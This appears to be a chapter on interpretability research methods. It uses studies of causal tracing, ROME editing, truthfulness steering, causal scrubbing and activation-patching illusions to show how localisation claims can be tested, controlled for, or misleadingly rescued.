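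The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's scores in this test left little variation for tracing to explain. They averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% explained by the choice of layer probably comes from poor edits in the last layer. Hase and colleagues also scored the edits on paraphrases, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation. Tracing could have explained much more there, but it added only 2.4 percentage points.

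Another possible excuse is that the model spreads each fact over so many layers that an edit to any layer will affect part of it. Hase and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and found that tracing added 0.2 points. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

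The layer that tracing identifies for a fact may also depend on how the prompt is worded. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, traced the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL under three wordings. They got layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These few examples were chosen to demonstrate a software tool, so they don't show how common the problem is. If it is common, tracing one sentence is unlikely to identify the best layer for editing the fact.

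### Four attempts to reconnect tracing and editing

Hase and colleagues could have stopped at the null result. They suspected, however, that tracing and editing disagreed because the two procedures give the model different jobs. Tracing recovers a true answer from a prompt with a noisy subject, while ROME installs a false answer for a normal prompt. So they designed four new editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely in one way or another:

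- **Tracing Reversal** keeps the normal prompt but changes the target. The edit should make the model give whatever answer it gave when noise hid the subject, which takes it back to the starting point of a trace.
- **Fact Erasure** makes the true answer less probable. Knowing where a fact is might help someone delete it even if it does not help them write over it.
- **Fact Amplification** makes the true answer more probable than it already is.
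- **Fact Forcing** adds noise to the subject, as tracing does, and makes the model give the true answer anyway.

They tried each task with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. Fine-tuning here means further training with a limit on how far each weight may move. The table uses their example of a university in Madrid, and its last column gives the range across the four methods.

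| Task | Goal of the edit for "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" | Extra variance that tracing explains, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Raise the probability of "Sweden" | 0.1–0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Raise the probability of the answer to the noisy prompt | 0–1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Lower the probability of "Spain" | 0–0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Raise the probability of "Spain" | 0–1.1 |
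| Fact Forcing | Raise the probability of "Spain" when noise hides the subject | 0.3–3.2 |

Tracing hardly helps with Erasure or Amplification, even though they push the true answer in opposite directions. It helps somewhat more with Forcing, which has the same target as Amplification but uses a noisy subject. The noisy subject therefore seems to connect tracing with editing.

Even so, the connection is weak. When Hase and colleagues used fine-tuning for Fact Forcing, tracing added about 3 points, but it added less than 1 point when they used ROME or MEMIT. The 3-point gain was statistically significant (p < .0001) but has little practical use, because nobody needs to edit a model to answer questions whose subject is noise. Even for this task, they found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose a layer.

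### How a selective report could have misled

After a failure, Hase and colleagues tried four more tasks and three more editing methods, and they found a success. A researcher trying to rescue the failed claim would do much the same, but this was not a post hoc rescue because they never used the success to support that claim. Their abstract begins with the failure, their tables include all 20 combinations of task and method, and they limit their conclusion about Fact Forcing to that task.

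A less open paper could have used the same numbers to claim that causal tracing predicts where fine-tuning succeeds, by reporting only the Fact Forcing task. On that task, the tracing effect alone explained 10% of the variation in fine-tuning success, a correlation of about 0.32. But tracing and layer together explained only 3 percentage points more than the layer alone, because some layers tend to have both larger tracing effects and more successful edits. A reader who saw only the 0.32 would think tracing is much more useful for editing than it is.

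Correcting for the number of attempts would not have exposed the problem, because a p-value below .0001 is still significant after correcting for 20 comparisons. Fourteen of the 20 comparisons had p-values that low, including the one for ROME on the original task, where tracing added 0.1 points. Each comparison used thousands of edits, enough to make a trivial effect significant. Simmons and colleagues calculated false-positive rates for effects that don't exist, but the danger here is a real effect that is too small to matter, on a task that nobody set out to improve.

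The follow-up was more useful than a rescue would have been. Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing is used to find where the model's activations carry information about a fact as it reads a prompt, and editing is used to find which weights a researcher can change to get another answer. They suggest that an edit can override information that the model gathers in other layers, writing that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, because rearranging a model's layers usually damages it badly.

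An example from Benz and colleagues fits the idea of overriding. Before an edit, GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and the first sign of this answer appeared among its top candidate words at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the new answer developed differently, with "Germany" already the top candidate at layer 24. Editing at layer 7, the layer identified by the trace, gave similar results.

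Tracing still had some value because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, which is on average the best token to edit. Hase and colleagues note that nobody had yet checked this for individual facts, as they themselves had done for layers.

### Steering a model towards the truth

The same question arises for traits. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues tried to make language models more truthful by changing a small number of attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs, to train a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. In LLaMA-7B, the probe on the best head was 83.3% accurate, while the probes on many heads were no more accurate than guessing.

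They then steered the heads with the most accurate probes by adding ασθ to each head's output, where θ is a direction that separates true from false answers, σ is the typical spread of the activations along it, and α is a strength chosen by trial and error. This raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

Li and colleagues said that they made no claim to understand what the intervention does inside the model, and they did not conclude that truthfulness resides in those heads. But many studies do draw that kind of conclusion from a successful edit. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used the truthfulness experiment to test this reasoning.

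Wang and Veitch's first results seemed to support localisation. They steered the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that had the best probes, then did the same with 16 random heads, repeating the random choice 16 times. They measured success by multiplying a score for truthfulness by one for informativeness, because a model that always says "I have no comment" is truthful but useless. Steering the chosen heads worked far better than steering random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect.

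Wang and Veitch saw a flaw in this control. A head's activations determine both whether it ranks among the best 16 and the direction in which to steer it. If a probe can't tell true from false at some head, the direction computed from that head's activations will be mostly noise, and steering along it will fail even if a better direction exists. The random heads might therefore have done worse because they got worse edits.

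### Finding the best edit at each site

A fair comparison gives every set of heads the best edit that it can support. Wang and Veitch approximated this with a method that developers use to train models on preferences. For a question x with a truthful answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, define

m = log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)],

where π₀ is the original model's probability and π is the edited model's. The margin m measures how far the edit has shifted the model towards the truthful answer. Training brings m close to a fixed target, 1/(2τ), by making (m − 1/(2τ))² as small as possible. Because the target is finite, the edit has no reason to keep pushing once it has done enough, which helps to protect the model's other behaviour.

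The edit also has to stay at the chosen heads. In each layer, a matrix W combines the outputs of the heads, o. Wang and Veitch added a term (a · o)Wb to the result. The vector b specifies what to add at each head, and they set it to zero everywhere except at the chosen heads. The number a · o sets the strength and can change from one token to the next. Training finds both the direction and the strength, whereas the researcher fixes them in ordinary steering.

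Wang and Veitch applied the same training to all the heads to set an upper limit. The best edit at the 16 chosen heads did about as well as this. The best edits at random sets of 16 heads were often just as good, even though the same random sets had failed under ordinary steering. Without that comparison, the result at the chosen heads would have looked like very strong evidence for localisation.

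Random sites are the right comparison because an edit tests the claim that a site carries a trait, and a useful test is one that a wrong site would usually fail. If random sites pass as often as the chosen one, the false positive rate equals the true positive rate, and a pass leaves the claim exactly as probable as it was before. Comparing the edited model with the unedited one shows only that the edit works, not whether an edit at a random site would work as well.

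### The defence that 16 heads is too many

Defenders of localisation could reply that editing sixteen heads, like rewriting half a model, may give an optimiser enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour. If so, a much smaller edit would be a better test.

Wang and Veitch ran that test by drawing 24 single heads at random and searching for the best edit at each one. Five of the 24 worked as well as editing all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. So even a nearly perfect result from editing one head in 1,024 does not identify where the model stores truthfulness, because several other heads would have worked as well.

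The number five also helps explain the result for sets of 16. If about a fifth of all heads can do the job alone, a random set of 16 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 42%, or roughly 70 to 430 heads. Even the low end of that range is too many to call any one of them *the* truthfulness head.

Still, 19 of the 24 heads did not match the full edit, so location matters for steering, but probe accuracy did not pick out the good locations. The case against a single-head edit also has a gap. Wang and Veitch limited the heads at which the edit can write, but their formula lets the strength a · o depend on the output of every head in the layer, so an edit at one head may use what the other 31 heads have computed. Holding the strength constant would show how much this matters.

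Editing the heads with accurate probes did work slightly better than editing random heads on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to give a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. A researcher committed to localisation could have switched to this measure and claimed that the heads hold what the model "knows", if not what it says. Wang and Veitch mention this interpretation but warn that their results are not rigorous evidence for it. They also cite work showing that activation patching can change a model's output through a pathway the model was not using.

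Their experiment covers one trait, one model and one set of questions, so some behaviours may still be located at a particular site. But it shows that a successful edit cannot establish that a behaviour is located at the edited site unless it is compared with edits of equal quality at other sites.

### Diffusion language models

Causal tracing and ROME were designed for models that generate text from left to right, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. When such a model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", its computation at "Needle" cannot use "downtown". A masked diffusion model instead starts with blanks where the answer should go and fills them in over several steps, and every token can draw on every other token throughout. Facts might therefore trace to a different place in these models.

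In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) used tracing on two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. As in comparable left-to-right models, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, although the effect was weaker and more spread out. Park and Jo then applied an edit to four layers at a time, moving through the model, and compared its success with the tracing effect. The rank correlation between the two was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream.

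Noisy tracing is unlikely to explain the mismatch in Dream, because two other localisation methods agreed with tracing almost perfectly (0.98 for both). The mismatch arose because edits kept working in later layers, where the tracing effect had faded. In DiffuGPT-m, another diffusion model, tracing peaked at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded more often at the last token (91%) than at the first (62%).

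The 0.98 does not overturn the result from GPT-J, since both findings could hold in one model. Park and Jo compared averages for each group of layers, as Meng and colleagues had done, and used different facts for tracing and editing. Hase and colleagues tested whether the trace of a fact predicts the best layer for editing that same fact. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by trying all the options on 500 facts instead of relying on the traces.

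They also found that editing at a good location was not enough. When the new answer was one token long, edits to LLaDA succeeded 92% of the time. With four tokens, success fell to 27%, while in LLaMA-3, a left-to-right model of the same size, it fell only from 98% to 89%. Park and Jo suspected that the edit had prepared LLaDA only for an answer that was still entirely blank, whereas the model also has to work from partly filled answers when it produces a longer one. To test this, they filled in one correct token of a four-token answer themselves. In 53% of the cases that had been right until then, the model got at least one of the remaining tokens wrong. Including partly filled answers when computing the edit, at the same layers as before, raised success from 27% to 73%. Extra computation without the partly filled answers raised it only to 39%.

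*TimeROME-DLM* (2026) reports that the usual peak at one token disappears in masked diffusion models, and that edits at the old site either wreck other knowledge or change nothing. This conflicts with Park and Jo's result, perhaps because the methods differ. Park and Jo traced a single pass through the model, while *TimeROME-DLM* traces activations over the successive steps in which the model fills the blanks. A peak could exist within one pass and move from step to step.

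Tracing has also helped researchers improve an edit. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) first restored ten neighbouring layers of LLaDA at a time and saw two peaks, at layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25. When they examined single layers, they found that the second peak was the sum of many small effects, none above about 3%. Only the first layer had a large effect of its own, which came from its attention. They then cut the connections this attention uses, one kind at a time. When the subject's tokens could draw only on the words for the relation, such as "is located in", 84% of the effect remained.

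Guo and colleagues learned something from this about what to edit as well as where. In a left-to-right model, the key for a fact depends on the subject and whatever came before it. In LLaDA it also depends on how the question describes the relation, so an edit computed from one sentence will miss many other phrasings. Guo and colleagues therefore computed their edit from many partly hidden versions of the sentence, including some in which the model had to predict the subject from the answer. On a test of such reversed questions, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. Editors designed for left-to-right models raised accuracy by less than three percentage points. These results support their account of the key, but not the separate claim that no other layers would work as well.

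### When a located site beats a random one

Some newer studies include all or part of the comparison that Wang and Veitch called for. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) concerns unlearning, in which researchers try to remove a dangerous ability from a model. It compares editing the modules that causal tests picked out with editing random sets of the same size, using WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. When the edit covered a small or moderate number of modules, editing the located ones generally lowered the model's score much more. With larger edits, the gap often narrowed.

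This is evidence that the located modules are special under that intervention. But the study applied the same intervention to both the located and the random modules. Wang and Veitch's random heads also did worse than the located ones under a shared intervention, and caught up only when each set got its own best edit. Removing an ability may depend more on location than adding a trait does, because a deletion has to reach whatever the model uses for that ability. Hase and colleagues found no sign of this for single facts in GPT-J, where tracing added at most 0.3 points for Fact Erasure, but an ability that draws on many facts could be different.

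It takes less work to try a weak version of the intervention first. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, computed steering directions for 3,000 questions and counted an effect only if it exceeded 95% of the effects of random directions. In a small Qwen model, the best kind of direction passed at one or more strengths for 13.1% of questions, while random directions, which also had several chances, passed for 9.5%. In another Qwen model, the figures were 32.0% and 8.6%. Measures of localisation, such as how clearly the activations separated right answers from wrong ones, did little to predict which directions would work. Unsurprisingly, the best predictor of the response to pushes of 0.25 and 0.5 was the response to a weak push of 0.1. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) found a similar gap between localisation and steerability for sign errors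 in mathematics.

None of these studies can check its results against a known location, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Comparing localisation methods shows only whether they agree, as three of them did in Dream. *LACUNA* (2026) provides models in which researchers know which parameters encode a piece of knowledge, and these can serve as a positive control. If a method can't find knowledge in a known place, its failure elsewhere is weak evidence about the model. Success on these models is less conclusive, because knowledge that researchers have put in a known place may be more neatly localised than knowledge that a model has picked up in training.

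Locating the source of a behaviour can also help with editing one model but not another. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used people's corrections of AI agents to trace the source of the agents' mistakes, then trained only the layers where the causal effect was strongest. In a Qwen model, training layers 24 to 31 met every criterion in all three runs and beat ordinary fine-tuning on the corrections. The method failed in models from other families. Gemma and Nemo collapsed, OLMo-3 lost behaviour it should have kept, and the results for Phi-4 were unstable.

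The researchers had two hypotheses about which models the method would suit. One was based on the depth of the causal peak, and the other on how far the direction behind the agent's decisions was mixed up with its writing style. They wrote both down before testing them on new model families, and both failed. They had also agreed in advance when to stop, so they did not look for a third hypothesis.

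## Using toy models and simpler tasks after a failure

When an intervention fails on an ordinary model, the researcher rarely knows what success would have looked like inside it. This is easier to know in a toy model, a small network trained on one narrow task. Researchers can learn a lot about their methods from toy models and easier tasks, but a larger model or a harder task may not work the same way.

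### What a positive control adds to a null result

A positive control is a test in which the effect should appear if the method works. For example, one could add d and check whether M's answer to "Is Paris in France?" changes. If it does, steering works in M and the null result on T counts against the claim. If it doesn't, the null result may be due to the method.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Say the claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the steering method has a 50% chance of working in this model. A working method detects a true effect 80% of the time, and in every other case the test comes out positive 5% of the time. A null result then lowers the claim's chance of being true from 50% to 38%. If a perfectly reliable control shows that the method works, the chance falls to 17%. If the control shows that the method is broken, the chance returns to 50%, because the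 first test could not have detected the effect.

The control has to share the parts of the experiment suspected of causing the failure. A control at another layer, or with another direction, could pass even if the original set-up is broken.

### The realization effect in Gemma

People who have lost money at a casino but have not yet settled up tend to take more risk, hoping to win it back. Once the loss is settled, they tend to take less. Economists call this the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether language models show it. They first described gains and losses to 25 models and asked each for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Across more than 54,000 responses, the framing changed the answers, but not in the human pattern. For example, the models' wagers rose after larger settled losses instead of falling.

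Walsh and Barkett then moved from testing behaviour to examining the activations of one small model, Gemma 3 4B. They took 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or already settled, and subtracted the average layer-18 activations for the open versions from those for the settled ones. On new prompts, the settled version scored higher along the resulting direction in 91% of another 756 pairs, in 81% of the 324 casino and finance pairs they later used for steering, and in 26 of 28 pairs written by a different model.

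Prompts that scored one standard deviation higher drew wagers 84 francs larger, but they also differed in topic, amount and other ways. When Walsh and Barkett adjusted for those differences, the gap shrank to 5 francs, which is indistinguishable from zero.

They then steered the model on 648 prompts. A positive strength pushes the model towards "settled" and a negative one towards "open", so the two should have opposite effects if the direction controls risk-taking.

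| Steering strength | Average change in wager (francs) | Average change in risk level (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

Wagers rose slightly whichever way Walsh and Barkett pushed, and the median change was zero for both measures at every strength. In the last column, the risk level falls steadily as the push towards "settled" grows, which could be used to rescue the claim. But the changes are less than a tenth of a point, there are no error bars, and about a quarter of the replies at each strength dropped out of the comparison, many because they broke the required format. Walsh and Barkett did not use the pattern to save the claim, but it is worth testing on new prompts.

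The positive control used the same scenarios but asked Gemma only to label each one "realized" or "paper". Even if the direction has no influence on wagers, pushing towards "settled" should produce more "realized" labels. The share of "realized" labels rose from 14.0% to 19.8% at a strength of +100 and fell to 12.0% at −100. Both changes were as expected, but accuracy stayed between 51% and 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

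So the control was inconclusive, partly because the task was not easy for Gemma, which labelled most scenarios "paper" before any steering. Walsh and Barkett also used a different direction in the control, computed from all their recorded prompts, and mistakenly duplicated the instructions in some of the prompts. They call the result diagnostic evidence and recommend rerunning the control with the original direction.

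Walsh and Barkett concluded that Gemma represents whether an outcome is settled but that this direction does not reliably control its choices. They think the direction most likely tracks the meaning of the scenario without affecting the process that picks the numbers. They argue that the steering was not too weak, because a negative push should at least have reversed the effect. That argument would be stronger with error bars, since noise can hide a small reversal. They limit the null result to this model, layer 18 and steering at the final token, and suggest trying layers 14 to 22.

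A second control could have distinguished between two of the remaining explanations. The researchers could have computed a direction from prompts that Gemma answers with high and low wagers, then steered with it at layer 18. If the wagers had changed, that would have shown that steering at this layer can affect them, and the failure of the "settled" direction would have been much stronger evidence against the claim. If the wagers had not changed, the problem would more likely have been the layer or the token.

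### Resampling ablation

Small models allow a stricter kind of check, in which researchers test an account of the whole computation. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method for doing this. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, built it on a form of ablation that replaces a component's activation with neither zero nor an average, but with the activation from another input:

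1. Run the model on one input and record how well it does.
2. Pick a second input at random, run the model on it, and save the component's activation.
3. Run the first input again with the saved activation in place of the component's own.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and compare the average performance with the original.

If a component carries no information that the task needs, resampling it (replacing its output with its output on another input) should leave performance about the same. Suppose a component always adds the same constant, and later layers depend on it. Setting the component to zero will damage the model, which could mislead a researcher into thinking that the component responds to the input. Resampling leaves the constant in place and avoids giving later layers a value that the component never produces.

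Causal scrubbing swaps activations throughout a model at once, wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. In one of Redwood's illustrations, a model receives three numbers and has to determine whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). The first number is above 3 in both, so if the hypothesis is right, swapping A's activation between them should make no difference. B's activation can't be swapped between them, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input.

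The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it picks a random input that matches the current one on whatever that component supposedly represents, and substitutes the component's activation on that input. These replacements preserve only the information that the model uses according to the hypothesis. Redwood scored the result on a scale where 100% means that the model's loss (its average error) is unchanged and 0% means that it does as badly as if someone had shuffled the right answers.

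### Brackets and repeated phrases

The first model Redwood tested had three layers and classified strings of brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Based on earlier work, the researchers believed that two attention heads checked the count and whether the string began with an opening bracket, while a third checked the nesting.

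When the hypothesis also specified how the first two heads got their information, it recovered 88% of the performance. Adding detail about the third head instead recovered 84%, and adding both recovered 72%. The account was therefore partly right, but its errors reduced performance more as it became more specific. Even 72% is less impressive than it sounds, because it corresponds to a loss of about 1.2, while a model that ignored the brackets and gave every string the same well-chosen probability of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed model did worse because it often gave a high probability to the wrong answer.

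The second model had two attention-only layers. Redwood studied how it continues a repeated phrase, a behaviour called induction, for example by predicting "Potter" after "Harry" because "Harry Potter" appeared earlier. In the usual account, one head records which token came before each token, and a later head uses that record to find the earlier "Harry" and copy what followed. This account recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers then let the later head compare three tokens in a row and let more information through from the first layer, which raised the figure to 86%.

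The initial score of 35% is more reliable than the later 86%, because the researchers chose the revisions after seeing the low score, and each pathway they added forbids some of the swaps that could have hurt performance. At the extreme, a hypothesis that everything matters would score 100% and explain nothing. The rise to 86% probably comes partly from a better account of the model and partly from a more permissive one. Testing on new text could show whether the revisions fit only the original examples, but a reader would still have to judge how much the revised hypothesis rules out.

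A high score also doesn't prove a hypothesis. Redwood Research notes that if two features always occur together in the data, the method can't show which one a component detects.

### Adding three-digit numbers

Arithmetic suits this kind of work because the intermediate steps are known. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) divides addition into smaller tasks, such as adding a pair of digits, working out whether the previous column produces a carry, and noticing when a column adds up to 9. The last task matters because a carry into such a column passes on to the next. In 395 + 207, the ones column makes 12 and carries 1. The tens column adds up to 9, so the carried 1 makes it 10 and produces another carry, giving 602.

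In a toy model that does addition, a researcher can predict the specific wrong answer that a patch should produce. The sum 395 + 204 is 599 and needs no carry, while 395 + 207 is 602 and needs a carry from the ones column. The researcher could copy an activation from the second run into the first. If the activation represents only the carry, the answer should change from 599 to 609. If the answer becomes 602, the activation also encodes the ones digit. If it becomes 731, the patch has probably just disrupted the model. Few experiments on ordinary language models allow predictions this exact.

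*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me about the gap between describing*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes experiments on a model with 599,296 parameters that had learned three-digit addition. Probes decoded the output digits perfectly on new examples and the carries almost perfectly. Activation patching then identified some attention components with strong effects. The experimenter fixed this list of candidates before testing them on untouched data, requiring effects in both directions and no change to unrelated digits. Some candidates passed, but others that had fitted the arithmetic well during the search failed.

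The failures are informative because many of the usual excuses don't apply. The model was good at the task, the right answers were certain, and examples took almost no effort to generate. Even under those conditions, a search through components can produce convincing mistakes. A good fit on the examples used for the search is therefore even weaker evidence when the supposed variable is "truth" or "intent".

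### A patch that uses a pathway the model does not

A toy model can also reveal a fault in a method that would be hard to see elsewhere. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used a network with three hidden units to show that a patch can change the output exactly as intended through a pathway the network never uses.

In a version of their network with the units reordered, an input x produces the hidden units (x, x, 0), and the output weights are (1, 0, 2). The output is 1·x + 0·x + 2·0 = x, so the network copies its input through the first unit. The second unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output because its weight is 0. The third unit is dormant, which means it could change the output but always stays at 0.

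To patch along a direction v of length one, the researcher replaces only the part of the hidden state h that lies along v with the corresponding part from another run, h′:

h_patched = h + (h′ · v − h · v)v

At x = −1, the units are h = (−1, −1, 0) and the output is −1. Patching from x = 1, where h′ = (1, 1, 0), along v = (0, 1, 1)/√2 replaces h · v = −1/√2 with h′ · v = 1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2·v = (0, 1, 1) to h. The patched units are (−1, 0, 1), and the output is 1·(−1) + 0·0 + 2·1 = 1.

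The output has flipped from −1 to 1, as if the input had changed, but the first unit, which normally carries the signal, is still at −1. The disconnected unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch wrote part of that difference into the dormant unit.

| What the researcher patches | Units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| Second unit | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
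| Third unit | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| Along (0, 1, 1)/√2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along (0, 1, −1)/√2 | (−1, 0, −1) | −3 |

Patching the second or third unit alone has no effect, but patching a combination of them can, for the reason given in the last row. The directions (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1) have equal and opposite effects, which cancel whenever the network runs normally. Patching along only one of them removes the cancellation.

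Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task in which the model has to name Mary as the person John hands the milk to. They patched the model by copying activity between sentences that named the two people in opposite orders, and scored each patch by how far it reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score of 100% means that the patch removed the preference on average. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task, and patching the whole MLP did not reduce the preference, scoring −8%. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it gives the desired output. The trained direction in the same MLP scored 46.7%.

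The researchers suspected that the trained direction mixed disconnected and dormant parts. The MLP turns 3,072 internal numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activity are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, the score dropped from 46.7% to 13.5%. The same test on a direction trained on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, lowered the score only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

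Someone determined to show that this MLP carries the order of the names could present the 46.7% as a success after the −8%. The location and task would be the same, and only the intervention would change, from patching everything to patching a trained part. This rescue would be especially convincing because the new intervention sounds more precise.

Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit of the weights to change a fact. Such an edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the fact was stored in the edited weights. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not predict where edits succeed.

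### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the supposed illusions reflect the ordinary way networks spread information over many units. Their main technical objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. Even the first unit in the toy network, which plainly carries the signal, has a disconnected part. Its direction (1, 0, 0) is the sum of (0.2, 0, 0.4), which lies along the output weights, and the disconnected part (0.8, 0, −0.4), which has no effect on the output. Patching with only the first of these moves the output from −1 to −0.6, or 20% of the original effect.

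But this calculation depends on the vector's length. The patching formula assumes a length of one, and (0.2, 0, 0.4) is shorter. Wu and colleagues expected that rescaling it would make the loss of effect even larger, but using the rescaled vector restores the full change from −1 to 1. But the same is true of the illusory direction (0, 1, 1)/√2. A network with one output has only one connected direction, so the test reduces both candidates to that direction and can't tell them apart. In GPT-2's MLP, with up to 768 connected dimensions, the test can still give different results for different candidates.

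Makelov and colleagues had conceded that if one rotates the axes of the toy network, the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and the "real" one looks like a mixture of disconnected and dormant parts. The toy network shows how a patch could mislead, but evidence that patches do mislead has to come from models like GPT-2, where attention heads and MLPs are distinct parts that researchers can test separately.

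Wu and colleagues thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The trained direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they took as a failure to find anything. They also objected to the percentage score, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the score because several components often contribute to the same task, so one that closes half the gap matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that, in a separate experiment, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may not work for any other pair.

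The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that changes the answer in most cases, and neither thinks that the layer-8 MLP normally supplies the order of the names. They disagree about what to call a patch that works through a route the model does not normally use. Wu and colleagues wrote that well-supported examples would be "interesting evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

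Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proposed a way to measure the problem without deciding what to call it. They compared the effect of patching each trained direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. They proved that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. The sum is exact in the toy network, where patching the whole state raises the output by 2. The first unit contributes 2, the illusory direction contributes 2, and the direction that cancels it contributes −2. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

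They found that DAS often picks such parts because the usual training objective keeps rewarding a bigger effect. In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, for example, intervening on a trained direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Across fourteen models, most of this excess disappeared when they changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the input.

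By this standard, the MLP result in GPT-2 is suspicious, since patching the trained direction scored 46.7% and patching the whole MLP scored −8%. But the comparison would not catch the illusion in the toy network, where the misleading patch has the same effect as patching everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that whether to call an effect an illusion remains a question of interpretation. For a researcher with a failed claim, the comparison matters more than whether the effect is called an illusion, because a trained direction that succeeds where the whole state fails is poor evidence that the model normally uses that location.

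### From a small model to a larger one

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) shows what a simple task can establish and how far the findings apply. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state, a hidden bit, depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the model's internal record of that bit without changing the written text. Because they knew the rules, they could work out what the next state should be if the model was using the edited record.

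A Qwen model's next state followed the edited record in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the model was computing with the edited state and not merely being pushed towards a particular answer. This is a positive control for the idea that researchers can edit a model's internal state, at least in a model trained to write its state down.

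Shih and colleagues then examined ordinary steering on two language tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. If steering recreates the state that the model naturally uses, copying that natural state into one layer should work too. Yet copying it into one layer produced less than 2% of the effect of copying it into that layer and every later one. The steering vectors produced 54% and 82% of that effect, though they were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change. Steering evidently worked in some other way, which the state-tracking task alone could not have shown. The researchers tested only two pairs of model and task, both chosen because steering worked well there, so other cases may differ.

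Arithmetic raises the same difficulty. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained and analysed 44 small transformers that add, subtract or do both. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small model trained on multiplication builds an explicit representation of the carry if the format puts a space before each digit of the answer. But it also notes that the large pretrained models in earlier studies had training data that never forced them to carry systematically. *a geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that language models represent numbers as a group of circles in activation space. A carry mechanism found in a tiny adder is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about a large model, but the difference in training data and the circular representation are specific reasons to doubt it.

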